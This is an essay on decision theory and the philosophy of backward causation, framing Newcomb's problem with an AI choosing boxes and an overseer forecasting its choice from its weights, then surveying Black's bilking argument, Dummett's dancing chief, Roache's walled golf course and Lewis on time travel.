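# The bilking argument and forecasts of an AI's choice in Newcomb's problem

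## What is a Newcomb-style forecast of an AI's choice?

Newcomb's problem is a puzzle in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when it is uncertain what its actions will lead to. A predictor forecasts what an agent will do, uses that forecast to set the agent's payoff, and then lets the agent choose. The physicist William Newcomb devised the puzzle, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published the first discussion of it in 1969. Philosophers have disagreed about the right choice ever since.

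In most of that literature, a human makes the choice. Here an AI makes it, and the predictor is its overseer, the person or system that forecasts the AI's choice and sets the payoff. This makes the puzzle less far-fetched. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) point out in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* that people rarely meet exact copies of themselves or oracles about their own behaviour, whereas others can duplicate or inspect an AI's source code or weights, the learned numbers that determine its responses. They expect AI systems to face such situations often.

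### The boxes and the order of events

Suppose an overseer reads an AI's weights and the logs of its earlier choices, then writes down a forecast of its next choice. The AI can take a closed box alone, or take both the closed box and an open box holding $1,000. The overseer puts $1,000,000 in the closed box if the forecast is that the AI will take only that box, and leaves it empty if the forecast is that the AI will take both. The AI knows these rules and how good the overseer's record is, but not the forecast. It wants as much money as it can get and values every dollar equally.

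Events run in this order:

1. The overseer examines the AI.
2. The overseer records the forecast.
3. The overseer fills the closed box or leaves it empty, and seals it.
4. The AI thinks the matter over for as long as it likes.
5. The AI takes the closed box or both boxes, and keeps what it finds.

| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| AI takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| AI takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

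The sequence follows the one Neal (2026) sets out for human participants in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*. The fourth step must come where it does because if the AI did its thinking before the overseer made the forecast, that thinking could be an ordinary cause of the forecast, and the two decision theories described below might no longer give conflicting advice.

The overseer's accuracy, R, is the probability that the forecast matches the choice, and it must be the same for AIs that take one box and AIs that take both. High overall accuracy is not enough. If 99 out of 100 AIs take both boxes, an overseer that always forecasts "both boxes" is right 99% of the time but wrong about every AI that takes one box. The closed box is then always empty, so an AI that knows this has no reason to leave the $1,000 behind.

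### The case for one box and the case for both

Let R be 0.99. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent chooses the act that is the best news, that is, the act with the highest expected value conditional on doing it. If the AI takes one box, there is a 99% chance that the overseer foresaw this and put the million in. If it takes both, there is a 99% chance that the closed box is empty. The sums are:

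- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

An AI that follows EDT therefore takes one box.

Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the act whose causal consequences are best in expectation. The overseer sealed the closed box before the AI chose, so nothing the AI does now can fill it or empty it. Write p for the probability, in the AI's own estimate, that the million is inside. The same p goes into both sums:

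- One box: p × $1,000,000
- Both boxes: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Taking both boxes has an expected payoff $1,000 higher than taking only the opaque box, whatever p is. An AI that is 99% sure the opaque box is full expects $990,000 from taking it alone and $991,000 from taking both. If it is 99% sure the box is empty, it expects $10,000 and $11,000. The AI can reach the same conclusion without probabilities, because taking both pays $1,000 more in each column of the payoff table. Decision theorists call this a dominance argument.

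The EDT and CDT calculations differ only in the probability that the closed box is full. EDT uses 0.99 if the AI takes only the closed box and 0.01 if it takes both boxes, while CDT uses the same probability for both acts.

The overseer need not be anywhere near 99% accurate for the theories to conflict. With R left open, one box has the higher expected value under EDT when

R × 1,000,000 > (1 − R) × 1,001,000 + R × 1,000.

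The right-hand side simplifies to 1,000 + (1 − R) × 1,000,000. Collecting the terms in R gives 2,000,000 × R > 1,001,000, so R must exceed 0.5005, which means the overseer has to be only slightly more reliable than a coin toss. The threshold depends on the prizes, and would rise to 0.55 if the closed box could hold only $10,000.

Nozick presumed that everybody would take both boxes if the predictor's accuracy were only 0.6, and he held that the problem would divide people only if the predictor were almost certain to be right. Neal thinks many people would still take one box at 0.6. EDT clearly favors one box at that accuracy, with an expected payoff of $600,000 against $401,000 for both.

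Opinion was divided when the predictor was highly accurate. For *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974), Gardner gave his mathematical games column in Scientific American to Nozick, who had gone through the readers' letters. Of the first 148 correspondents, 89 favoured one box and 37 favoured both. Most of the others thought the set-up impossible or inconsistent, and five proposed to cheat.

Much of the appeal of one-boxing is that it earns more. At R = 0.99, a hundred AIs that take one box can expect a total of about $99 million, while a hundred that take both can expect about $1.1 million. Causal decision theorists accept these figures but deny that they show that one-boxing is rational. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, they reply that Newcomb's problem is an unusual case that rewards irrationality, and that an agent that gets the million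 would still have done better by taking both boxes. They can also grant that an agent that expects to face the problem should cultivate a disposition to take one box, since the predictor can detect that disposition when it makes its forecast.

Nozick favoured taking both boxes and supported this choice with a story about an inherited disease. A man does not know which of two men was his father. One of them carried a gene that kills its bearers in their middle thirties and also inclines them towards scholarship. The son would rather be an academic than a baseball player, but choosing the academic life would be evidence that he has the gene. Nozick wrote that choosing baseball for that reason would be "perfectly wild", because no career will change who his father was. One-boxers dispute the comparison between the closed box and the father. Nozick conceded that comparing a hard case with an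 easy one is not enough to settle it, and that whoever draws the parallel must also explain why one case seems so much harder. The story does establish the narrower point that an act can be strong evidence about a state of the world without giving the agent any influence over it.

### The same case as a causal model

A structural causal model makes this difference between evidence and influence precise. It is a set of equations, each showing how one variable is determined by its direct causes and by chance. A simple model of the overseer and the AI has four variables: C, the AI's predisposition at the time of the examination; F, the forecast; A, the AI's act; and M, the money the AI collects.

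- C := "one" or "both", with equal probability
- F := C
- A := C, except that chance reverses it in one run out of 100
- M := $1,000,000 if F is "one", plus $1,000 if A is "both"

The sign ":=" means that causation goes only from the right-hand side of an equation to the left, as Sjölander (2026) explains in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*. A causal graph is a drawing of the model, with an arrow from each variable on the right of an equation to the variable on its left. Unlike the equations, it shows only which variables depend on which, not what form the dependence takes. Here the arrows run from C to F, from C to A, and from both F and A to M.

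No arrow joins the forecast and the act, but they usually match because C is a common cause, an earlier factor that influences both. Among AIs that take one box, 99 out of 100 had the predisposition "one" when the overseer examined them, and so had a forecast of "one". The same holds for "both", so the model gives R = 0.99. Sjölander's own model of Newcomb's problem has more variables, but it also has no arrow from act to forecast, because the forecast comes first, and none from forecast to act, because the agent is unaware of the forecast.

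We can use the equations to ask about the AI's act in two ways. One is to observe it. If we observe that A is "one", we learn something about C, and through C about F. The expected payoff is $990,000 among AIs observed to take one box and $11,000 among those observed to take both, the same as the EDT figures.

An intervention is different. By the definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018), it overrides the normal equation for one variable and leaves the other equations unchanged. To intervene on the act, strike out the equation for A and write A := "one" in its place. This cuts the arrow from C to A. The predisposition is still "one" half the time, the forecast still copies it, and the expected payoff is $500,000. Write A := "both" instead and the payoff is $501,000. The gap is the familiar $1,000, and the p of the CDT calculation is one half. MacDermott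 and colleagues characterise the theories in just these terms: an agent following EDT conditions on its decision, and an agent following CDT intervenes on it. (Functional decision theory, a later rival, has the agent intervene on its decision rule, the procedure that maps what it knows to what it does.)

The common cause also reveals a weakness in the EDT case for taking one box. Suppose the AI can identify its own predisposition and finds that it is "one". In this model, it can then deduce that the million is in the closed box, whichever act it performs. Its act is no longer evidence about the forecast, so EDT now favours taking both boxes, which yields $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. The philosopher Ellery Eells argued along these lines that EDT, properly applied, agrees with CDT about Newcomb's problem.

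Critics answer that some agents do not know their own beliefs and desires, or how those produce their choices. Drawing on Simon Huttegger's work, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on causal decision theory adds that the two theories may still disagree if the predictor knows more about the agent's decision-making than the agent does. An overseer with access to an AI's weights could well be in that position, though this depends on how well the overseer can interpret them and how much the AI can discover about itself. Neal deals with the difficulty by stipulating that, in a proper Newcomb problem, nothing the agent knows while deliberating should change its estimate of the predictor's accuracy, whichever act it supposes it will choose.

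### Three questions about the forecast

The case for taking two boxes assumes that the choice does not cause the forecast. Nozick made this assumption explicit in 1969 when, as Neal notes, he declared that he would not consider influence backwards in time. But several readers who wrote to Gardner's column argued that if anyone could bring about the conditions of the problem, we might have to revise our view that backward causation, in which a cause occurs later than its effect, is impossible.

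CDT's recommendation depends on whether the choice causes the forecast. If it did, with 99% reliability, setting A to "one" would change what the overseer had put in the closed box. The causal sums would then be $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking two, so an AI following CDT would take one box too. The standard objection to causal arrows from a later event to an earlier one relies on bilking, which means observing an alleged earlier effect and then acting to prevent its alleged later cause. Max Black put the objection forward in 1956, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Backward Causation* (2001).

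Someone could change the forecast from outside whether or not the choice influences it. Suppose a clerk swaps the overseer's card before the overseer fills the box, so that it reads "both boxes" no matter what the examination found. In the model, this replaces F := C with F := "both". The closed box is now empty, but the AI doesn't know about the swap and chooses as it would have anyway. MacDermott and colleagues also observe that changing the prediction would not change the decision. The swap shows that the forecast does not cause the choice, but it can't show whether the choice causes the forecast, because intervening on F removes every arrow into F, including any arrow from A.

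Whether the AI can learn the forecast and defy it is a separate question. It can do so only if there is an arrow from F to A. The transparent version of the problem has this arrow because the agent sees what is in the boxes before choosing. An AI that reads "one box" on the card and then takes both has done what a bilker sets out to do. The original problem lacks the arrow, and the AI has no such opportunity, because the overseer keeps the card face down until the AI has chosen.

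## What is the bilking argument against causes that come after their effects?

An AI that could read the overseer's card before choosing could bilk. Defenders of the bilking argument hold that such opportunities rule out any cause that comes after its effect.

### From Dummett and Flew to Black

Philosophers wrote little about backward causation before the 1950s. David Hume had defined a cause as an object followed by another, and readers took "followed" to mean followed in time, which ruled out an effect before its cause. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the debate began in 1954, when Michael Dummett and Antony Flew disagreed about whether an effect can precede its cause. Dummett argued that the idea is logically consistent, as Hasan (2018) recounts in *Defending Backwards Causation against the Objection from the Ignorance Condition*. Flew held that it involves a contradiction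 in terms.

Thirty years later, in a review of *Consciousness and Causality*, Flew still blamed Dummett's answer on a confusion between senses of "necessary condition" and "sufficient condition". In the weakest sense, one event is sufficient for another if it never occurs without the other. The other event can come earlier or later. If a street is only ever wet after rain, a wet street in the evening is sufficient, in this sense, for rain in the afternoon, but it does not make the rain fall.

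Flew also introduced the word "bilk" to the discussion. It means to cheat someone of what they are owed. Black's 1956 version of the argument is the best known, although he never used the word, as Garrett (2022) notes in *Max Black and Backwards Causation*.

### Houdini and the coin

In Black's example, Houdini announces whether a penny will land heads or tails, and someone tosses it one minute later. They repeat this many times, and Houdini is always right. Black also stipulates that Houdini's answers don't influence the tosses, that the answers and the tosses have no common cause, and that nothing before or during an answer caused it. That leaves the later toss as the obvious candidate for the cause of each answer.

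Now suppose an experimenter hears Houdini say "heads" and pockets the penny instead of tossing it. Or suppose the experimenter has learned to make a penny land either way, hears "heads" and makes it land tails.

Commentators have usually treated Black's discussion of this case as a single argument, but Garrett finds two in it. The argument from mixed causes is about the toss that never happens:

1. Suppose that the tosses cause Houdini's earlier answers. (An assumption, made in order to refute it)
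2. Once Houdini has answered, someone can prevent the toss. (Empirical)
3. Sometimes someone does prevent it. (Empirical)
4. So the tosses cause Houdini's answers on some occasions and not on others. (Follows from 1 to 3)
5. That is impossible for answers of exactly the same kind. (Conceptual)
6. So the tosses never cause the answers, and backward causation is impossible.

The other argument is a dilemma about the toss that goes the wrong way:

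1. Either someone can make the coin fall contrary to Houdini's answer, or nobody can. (True by logic; which of the two holds is empirical)
2. If someone can, Houdini's answers will not always match the coin, so the perfect record in the story is impossible. (Conceptual)
3. If nobody can, the answers must be influencing the tosses, and the causation runs forwards. (Conceptual)
4. Either way, the tosses do not cause the answers, and backward causation is impossible.

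Black thought the dilemma was the better argument. He admitted that it would be extraordinary for an answer to influence how a coin lands, but he found this less absurd than an effect that precedes its cause.

The argument's empirical premises are modest, since nobody doubts that a person can pocket a penny. The dispute is over its conceptual premises. Black wrote only that mixed causes would be "hard, if not impossible, to reconcile" with the way people use causal words. Garrett points out that Black needs the stronger claim that reconciling them is impossible, because a merely odd result would not refute backward causation.

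### Could the answer have had another cause?

Jan Faye, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, accepts that a toss that never took place cannot have caused Houdini's answer. But it does not follow that the tosses that did take place caused nothing. Garrett compares the case to a light with two switches. The first switch turns the light on when it is down, and the second turns it on when the first is up. The light is on either way, but nobody infers that the first switch never turns it on. Philosophers call this pre-emption, in which one cause produces the effect and a backup would have produced it otherwise.

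On this diagnosis, Black confused particular events with kinds of event. If Tuesday's toss caused Tuesday's answer, not tossing the penny on Wednesday doesn't change that. Garrett suggests that Black may have assumed that causes operate only through laws without exceptions, so that tosses cause either all of Houdini's answers or none of them. Cases of pre-emption show that this assumption is false even for ordinary causes, such as flipping a light switch.

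The dilemma also has a gap. Houdini's record can stay perfect even if someone is able to make the coin disagree with him, as long as nobody does. If someone sometimes does, the record is no longer perfect, but the tosses may still have caused the answers in all the other trials.

Garrett proposes that when the penny stays in the pocket, the act of preventing the toss causes Houdini's answer, which the toss would otherwise have caused. Anything else that prevents the toss must also cause the answer, such as the tosser forgetting or dying, or a lightning strike. Two referees for the journal objected that this is not a familiar kind of pre-emption. Garrett grants that the account is gerrymandered. But a single coherent counterexample is enough to refute a claim of impossibility, and Garrett replies, following Hume, that nobody can rule out a causal connection in advance, however bizarre it is.

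Garrett adds that without some such account, we would have to concede that no possible world contains both backward causal chains and agents who can bilk them. *Agents, knowledge and backwards causation* (Garrett 2017) had earlier defended that conclusion on the ground that the power to bilk is absurd. Reluctance to accept the conclusion is not evidence against it, so the reply depends on whether the pre-emption story is coherent. It seems to be, but it leaves a good deal unexplained. If a penny is tossed, the side it lands on might explain why Houdini said "heads" and not "tails". But a penny in a pocket has no heads-or-tails result, and neither does a lightning strike, yet each would have to determine which word he said.

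The pre-emption story also makes backward causes less useful. In ordinary cases, an effect would not have happened without its cause. If the driver had not turned the key, for example, the car would not have started. In *Backwards Causation and Max Black's Abominable Conjunction* (2024), Garrett argued that preventable backward causes are different. If the experimenter had pocketed the penny on a day when the toss in fact caused "heads", Houdini would still have said "heads", but his answer would have had another cause.

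The toss therefore causes Houdini's answer but makes no difference to whether he gives it. Someone who hopes he said "heads" gains nothing by letting the toss go ahead. Likewise, if the choice of an AI following CDT caused the overseer's forecast only in this way, the AI would still take both boxes, because its choice would make no difference to the amount in the closed box.

### What if every attempt to bilk failed?

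Black's argument does not apply to worlds where nobody is around to prevent the later event, as Garrett also observes, or to worlds whose laws of nature forbid preventing it. Faye considers the bolder possibility that if a later event really causes an earlier one, anyone who tries to prevent the later event after the earlier one has occurred will fail. For example, one experimenter might reach for the penny and fumble it, so that it lands as Houdini said, and the next might trip.

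The answer from Black's dilemma is that repeated failure would be evidence that Houdini's announcements influence what happens next. This answer assumes that forward causation best explains why attempts at bilking succeed or fail, and *Bilking the bilking argument* (Roache, 2009) identifies that assumption as the argument's weak point. A defender can defend the assumption on grounds of simplicity, because any world with backward causation also contains forward causation, so an explanation that uses only forward causation assumes less. Roache set out to describe a world in which this defense fails.

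Earlier writers had defended backward causation by imagining observers who could not intervene to bilk it. Dummett imagined intelligent trees that could watch a world running in reverse but could not act on it. Michael Tooley imagined a golf course behind an indestructible wall. People on the near side see golf balls take off from the ground, fly to the golfers' clubs and come to rest at the golfers' feet. Light reaches them from the golf course, but they can send nothing back. Hanoch Ben-Yami objected that the observers could bilk if they got through the wall, and that whether they get through cannot change the nature of causation on the golf course.

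In Roache's version, people do get through the wall. Light passes through it in both directions, so golfers on one side see the cricket on the other side running backwards, and the cricketers see the golf running backwards. One day part of the wall collapses. A sceptic from each side, convinced that causation runs only one way, rushes across to prevent the alleged later causes of events already seen. The sceptics' own bodily and mental processes do not reverse when they cross.

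Roache argues that the two sceptics cannot both have the power to bilk. If a sceptic could bilk, this would prove that the causation on the far side did not really run backwards, but each sceptic's backward causation is the other's forward causation. Since nothing in the story favours either sceptic, neither has the power. Saying that earlier events cause the failures to bilk does not avoid backward causation, because what is earlier for the golfers is later for the cricketers. The causation behind one sceptic's failures still runs backwards relative to the causation behind the other's.

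The failures would seem less mysterious to the cricketers. They see a frustrated golfer climb in reverse through the hole, fail to stop the bowler, and run home backwards just before the batsman hits the ball. Each attempt fails for some unremarkable reason. The attempts always come just before the ball moves because, from the golfer's point of view, seeing the ball move was the motive for trying.

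Roache's argument needs the premise that two such regions could exist side by side. A defender of the bilking argument might reject it, and say that a world is impossible if two people in it ought to be able to interfere but cannot both succeed. The case is also of limited help with Houdini, because his answers are the only things in his world that appear to have later causes, and everything around them runs forwards. Simplicity does count in his case, and a long run of fumbled pennies would be better evidence that his answers influence the tosses than that the tosses cause his answers.

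### What Houdini says and the fact that he speaks

Faye also replies by separating the content of Houdini's answer from the physical event of answering. He describes three experiments. In one, nobody interferes, and the answers match the coin. In another, the experimenter always makes the coin land opposite to Houdini's answer. Houdini still speaks whenever someone is about to handle the coin, so the handling might prompt him to speak. In the third, Houdini says nothing when someone later prevents the toss, and only then.

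The experiment with opposite results is weak evidence for a backward cause. The experimenter waits for an answer and then arranges the coin to contradict it, so forward causation already explains why the answers correlate with how the coin is handled. The experiment with silences is more interesting, because a bilker who waits for an answer before acting never gets one. This experiment is consistent, and forward causation would have difficulty explaining the match between silences and preventions.

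Faye's distinction is less useful for forecasts. If the AI's choice influenced only whether the overseer wrote a forecast, not which one, the choice would not control whether the million was in the closed box.

### Changing the past and influencing it

In the bilking experiment, the experimenter notes down Houdini's answer, "heads", and then decides about the toss, assuming that the answer is already settled. An opponent can object that this assumption begs the question. If the past is fixed in the sense that nothing later can affect it, then backward causation is already ruled out, and the experiment adds nothing to the argument.

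However, if we drop the assumption and say that Houdini's answer at noon remains open until the toss at a minute past, we must also accept that what was once fixed can become open again, or that what was once true about noon can stop being true. Anyone who gives later events that power, but also holds that the past is permanently fixed and truths are permanently true, must conclude that Houdini both says and does not say "heads".

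Most defenders of backward causation claim only that a cause can influence the past, not that it can change it. Watering a plant today helps to make next week what it will be, but it doesn't change next week from a week with a dead plant into a week with a live one, because there is only one next week. Faye applies the same reasoning to the past. A backward cause would help to make the past what it was, and without that cause the past would have been different, but no past event would ever switch from one state to another.

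Lewis (1976), in *The Paradoxes of Time Travel*, relies on the same distinction. Travel into the past involves backward causation, because the traveller's departure helps cause an arrival years earlier. Lewis holds that nobody can change any event, past, present or future, but that people can make events different from how they would otherwise have been.

This answers the objection that backward causes would rewrite history, but the bilking objection is different. If the experimenter pockets the penny, Houdini's answer stays unchanged but its supposed cause never happens. The objection depends on whether the experimenter can do this when the toss really is the cause, and Lewis's account of "can" bears on that.

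His example is Tim, who hates his grandfather. Grandfather died in bed in 1957, but Tim builds a time machine, travels back to 1920, buys a rifle and practises. In 1921 he lies in wait with a clear shot at twenty yards. Down the street another sniper, Tom, is waiting for Grandfather's business partner, who will live until 1934. Tom is not a time traveller but is otherwise just like Tim. Tom can kill his target, and Tim is equally well equipped, yet Tim cannot kill Grandfather because Grandfather lived until 1957.

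Lewis answers that "can" means "compatible with certain facts", and the context determines which facts count. Lewis can speak Finnish if the only facts that count are that he has the larynx and nervous system for it, which an ape lacks. He cannot if the facts also include his never having learned it. In the same way, Tim's killing Grandfather is compatible with the facts about his rifle and his aim, but not with a larger set that includes Grandfather's survival. The argument produces a contradiction only if the set of facts changes midway. Tim will fail for some ordinary reason, perhaps because a noise distracts him or he loses his nerve.

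In the Houdini case, then, the experimenter can pocket the penny, judged by ordinary facts about hands and pockets. If the toss did cause the answer, the experimenter does not in fact pocket it. Lewis treats foreknowledge in a similar way. Tim's belief that he will fail is a fact about the moment when he holds it, but whether it is correct depends on what happens next. Likewise, a forecast card may read "one box" now, but whether it is right depends partly on a choice that the AI has yet to make.

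Several philosophers think Tim lacks the ability to kill Grandfather that Lewis grants him. Kadri Vihvelin argues that a person can do something only if they would, or at least might, succeed if they tried, and Tim would fail whatever he tried. Wasserman (2026), in an anniversary paper also called *The Paradoxes of Time Travel*, agrees with Vihvelin but finds it puzzling that Tim lacks this ability when nothing restrains him. He tentatively answers that people can do only what is compatible with their own causal history, and Grandfather's survival is part of Tim's.

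Garrett (2026), in *Concluding Notes on "The Paradoxes of Time Travel"*, keeps Lewis's solution but revises the reasoning behind it. If a garden gate stayed open all day on 1 May 1921, then Tim did not close it that day, but he may still have been able to. Grandfather's survival limits what Tim can do only because Tim would not exist without it.

Wasserman's and Garrett's proposals seem to have different implications for Houdini. Once an experimenter has heard "heads", that answer is part of their causal history, and so is the toss if it caused the answer. On Wasserman's proposal, the experimenter would then be unable to prevent the toss. On Garrett's, the experimenter can prevent the toss but won't, because their existence does not depend on it.

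Both descriptions are consistent, but neither explains why a long series of determined bilkers should all fail. Faye raises this problem for time travellers. A shaking hand or a fly in the eye may explain one missed shot, but if attempts of a certain kind always fail, that pattern needs a general explanation.

### Reliable, observable and defeatable causes

The replies refute Black's claim that backward causation is impossible, but a narrower result survives. Suppose the link between tosses and answers is reliable, so Houdini never gives an answer unless the coin later lands that way. Suppose the answer is observable, so someone can learn it before the toss without disturbing it. And suppose the toss is defeatable, so this person can stop or reverse it whatever Houdini has said, and will do so if they have decided to.

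If the person decides to pocket the penny whenever Houdini answers, the link fails as soon as he answers. It can survive only if Houdini says nothing for as long as the person keeps to the plan. If he must say either "heads" or "tails", and the person always produces the opposite, he can no longer preserve the link by staying silent. The equations describing this set-up have no solution. A backward cause therefore cannot be reliable, observable and defeatable at once when someone is determined to defeat it. In 1964 Dummett restated the bilking argument as a conflict among conditions much like these.

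The observer's knowledge of Houdini's answer matters because only an intervention that depends on the answer is sure to break the link between answer and toss. Garrett is right that the argument from mixed causes does not need this knowledge, since a tree that happened to fall on the coin tosser would serve Black's argument just as well. But the tree's fall would not depend on the answer. Houdini might always have been silent on the days when a tree was going to fall, and the link would then hold.

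Backward causation might therefore escape bilking if no one can observe the earlier effect in time to prevent its cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Retrocausality in Quantum Mechanics* (2019) describes Huw Price's proposal that finding out about the earlier event breaks its connection with the later one. Measurement in quantum mechanics could have that effect, so a bilker could never observe the earlier event without disturbing it. The philosopher David Albert holds that backward causation can affect only past events that have left no record, which makes it unobservable by nature. *Backward causation harder than it looks* objects that backward causation would then be widespread, since the past is full of trivial, unrecorded events such as coconuts falling in long-lost jungles.

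An overseer's forecast is not hidden in either of these ways. Even if the AI cannot see it, the overseer has a record of it and could switch the AI off before it chooses. The forecast would then exist without the choice that supposedly caused it.

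## When can someone sensibly act to influence what has already happened?

Dummett (1964), in *Bringing About the Past*, imagined people who try to use a backward cause, rather than defeat one as in the bilking argument. He granted that it looks absurd to do something now so that something else will already have happened, and he asked whether anyone could prove it absurd.

### The prayer and the air raid

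A father hears on the radio that a ship sank in the Atlantic two hours ago and that there were a few survivors. His son was on board, so he prays that his son was one of them. Dummett had heard that orthodox Jewish theologians consider such a prayer blasphemous because it asks God to alter the past, which is logically impossible. He replied that the father can be asking God to have saved his son at the time of the disaster, rather than to undo a drowning now, which would be impossible. Like a prayer made before the ship sailed, this prayer asks God to influence what happens without changing it.

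The father's prayer makes sense to someone who believes that God knows the future. When the ship went down, God already knew that the father would pray, and may have acted on that knowledge. Dummett saw that the same reasoning could apply between people, if people could have foreknowledge. Someone might do something so that another person "should have known" about it beforehand and acted differently. This closely describes an AI that takes one box so that the overseer will have foreseen the choice and put the million in. Dummett wrote five years before Nozick published Newcomb's problem, and he did not pursue the case of foreknowledge between people. He remarked only that if every attempt to affect the past is absurd, then foreknowledge must be absurd too. That would not rule out an overseer who works from an AI's weights, since inferring a choice from present evidence is ordinary prediction.

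A sceptic may say instead that the prayer is pointless, because it is too late if the son has drowned and unnecessary if he is alive. Dummett pointed out that the same argument, in the future tense, was popular in London during the wartime bombing. People reasoned that a bomb was either going to kill them in that raid or it wasn't. If it was, precautions wouldn't help, and if it wasn't, they didn't need any, so there was no point in going to the shelter.

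Dummett found the mistake in the part of the fatalist's argument about survivors. The fatalist goes from "you will not be killed" to "if you take no precautions, you will not be killed", and then concludes that precautions achieve nothing. The first step is valid only in a very weak sense of "if", in which a conditional is true whenever its second half is true. But in that sense, "if you take no precautions, you will be killed" is also true of anyone who does take precautions. The fatalist's conditional can therefore be true even when the precautions saved the person. The father can give the same reply with the tenses changed.

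This exposes a bad inference, but it does not show that any prayer or shelter works. Evidence that an act works has to come from elsewhere, because in so weak a sense of "if", it is also true that a survivor who wore a lucky hat would be killed if she did not wear it.

In *A Neglected Route to Realism about Quantum Mechanics*, Price answered the worry that a choice cannot be free if some earlier state already reflects it. Price argued that if truths about the future do not stop people from choosing, truths about the past that depend on their choices do not either. To reject this, an opponent would have to hold both that the fatalist's argument is valid and that statements about the future are not yet true or false.

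The argument for taking both boxes also considers two cases, a full box and an empty one, but it adds the premise that the choice does not influence which case is actual. A Londoner could not say this about the shelter. Staying in bed is more comfortable whether or not a bomb is about to fall on the house, but going to the shelter affects whether the bomb kills anyone. Dummett's reply to the fatalist therefore does not undermine the argument for two-boxing if the premise about influence is true.

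### The chief who dances for six days

Dummett's main example is a tribe that sends its young men on a lion hunt. They travel for two days, hunt for two days and take two days to come home, and observers then tell the chief whether they were brave. The chief dances for all six days to make them brave, although the hunt ends after the fourth. Dummett assumed the chief believed that dancing could affect the hunters from a distance, and asked whether anyone could persuade him not to dance on the last two days.

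If dancing on those days is logically absurd, it should be possible to show this whatever the facts are, so Dummett imagined evidence that supports the chief's belief. An earlier chief danced for only four days, with disastrous results. The present chief twice fell ill after four days, and both times the young men behaved badly. When critics tell him that the young men have already been either brave or cowardly, he answers as Dummett answered the fatalist.

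The critics point out that the chief never dances once he has heard the observers' report. They argue that what he knows cannot affect whether a dance works, so if dancing works before a report of cowardice, it should work after one too. But a dance after the report would have to change the past. The chief could reply that only dances performed in ignorance work. Dummett thought that nobody could argue the chief out of this without attacking his whole system of causal beliefs. Dummett still ruled the reply out, because it would make those beliefs too unlike ours for us to learn anything from the example.

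So the critics challenge the chief to dance after the observers have reported cowardice. An ordinary cause can't be tested this way. For example, nobody can ask a Londoner to try the shelter on a night when she is going to die in the raid, because picking out such a night requires taking into account whether she will be in the shelter.

If the chief accepts and dances, he must admit that dancing does not guarantee bravery. But he still has a motive to dance as long as dancing and earlier bravery go together often enough, and he can accept that dancing occasionally doesn't work.

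Something may prevent the chief from dancing. If he cannot move his limbs and nobody can discover why, the critics can say that the young men's bravery is what makes dancing possible. He would then be trying to dance in order to find out whether they had been brave. Ordinary obstacles, such as an attack by a neighbouring tribe on one occasion and a snake bite on another, do less damage to his case. He can call these accidents, unless they happen much more often after reports that the young men were not brave than at other times.

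Or he may dance and later discover that the report was false, that someone had bribed the observers and the young men had been brave. This possibility is absent from Black's story, where the experimenter hears Houdini say "heads" and has no reason to doubt it.

Dummett imagined the chief accepting the challenge again and again. If failures and accidents stay rare, he never has to stop believing in the dance, but many of the bad reports must then turn out to be false. Suppose that 15 out of 20 bad reports are false when he goes on to dance, but only 1 out of 20 when he does not. After a bad report, the chance that the young men were brave is 75% if he is going to dance and 5% if he isn't. He therefore has to consider what he is about to do before he can decide how far to trust the observers.

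### Three beliefs that do not fit together

The trials set three beliefs against one another:

- **Correlation.** Experience shows that the act makes it more probable that the earlier event occurred.
- **Control.** The agent can perform the act or not, as they choose.
- **Independent knowledge.** The agent can find out whether the earlier event occurred in a way that does not depend on whether they intend to perform the act.

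Dummett claimed that someone who holds all three beliefs can always carry out a series of trials that will force them to give up at least one, though he did not claim that the three contradict each other outright. The agent only has to try to perform the act whenever the news is bad. If the news is reliable and the agent succeeds in acting, the correlation breaks down. If the agent keeps failing to act, they lose their grounds for believing that they control whether they act. If the news keeps turning out to be wrong, they can no longer assume that it is reliable regardless of what they plan to do.

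Nobody holds all three beliefs about the future. A person who goes to the shelter to survive does not think she could learn whether she will survive without considering whether she will go. We treat the past differently because we assume that independent knowledge of any past event is possible, at least in principle. Dummett suggested that this assumption may be part of what people mean when they say that the past cannot be changed, in which case their claim is not a tautology.

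Most people would sooner give up correlation or control than independent knowledge, a preference Dummett called a prejudice. He knew of no argument that would force the chief to share it if events went as they do in the story, and the chief could then sensibly speak of dancing in order that the young men should have been brave. The chief's control can be imperfect, as long as bad news does not make him more likely to fail when he tries to dance, and Dummett did not require even this to hold strictly.

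Dummett partly acknowledged a problem with this position. The chief learned that dancing goes with bravery by trusting observers. If he treats his own dancing as a reason to reject their reports that the men were not brave, he risks protecting the correlation from the same kind of evidence that established it. The bribes are evidence, independent of the dance, that a report was false. Without a steady supply of such evidence, the chief would be dismissing reports only because he had danced.

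### Does the chief have to be ignorant?

Philosophers disagree about whether Dummett's defence works only for agents who do not know what happened. Hasan argues that Hanoch Ben-Yami, Jeanne Peijnenburg and Samuel Gorovitz all wrongly attribute that restriction to Dummett.

The text mostly supports Hasan. Dummett did not let the chief say that the dance works only when he is ignorant of the outcome, and had him dance after hearing bad news. The chief keeps some evidence about the hunt and loses only the evidence whose strength is unaffected by his plans. The prayer is a likelier source of the confusion. The father stops praying once he is convinced that the announcer correctly left his son off the list of survivors. Dummett concluded that the prayer was an untypical example because it never gives anyone a reason to distrust the ordinary ways of finding out about the past.

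Garrett (2016), in *Dummett on Bringing About the Past*, sees no greater conceptual difficulty in affecting the past than in affecting the future, but rejects Dummett's view that the agent's knowledge must be limited. Garrett (2020), in *Michael Dummett, Reasons to Act, and Bringing About the Past*, reconstructs two sceptical arguments from Dummett's article and accepts Dummett's reply to only one.

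Good news is the easier case for Garrett's view. A woman who knows that she will survive a raid because she is on her way to a deep shelter still has a reason to keep walking. A chief who hears that the young men were brave might think that he, too, still has a reason to perform his dance. But if he can hear the good news and then not dance, he can bilk, and the trials start again with good reports instead of bad ones.

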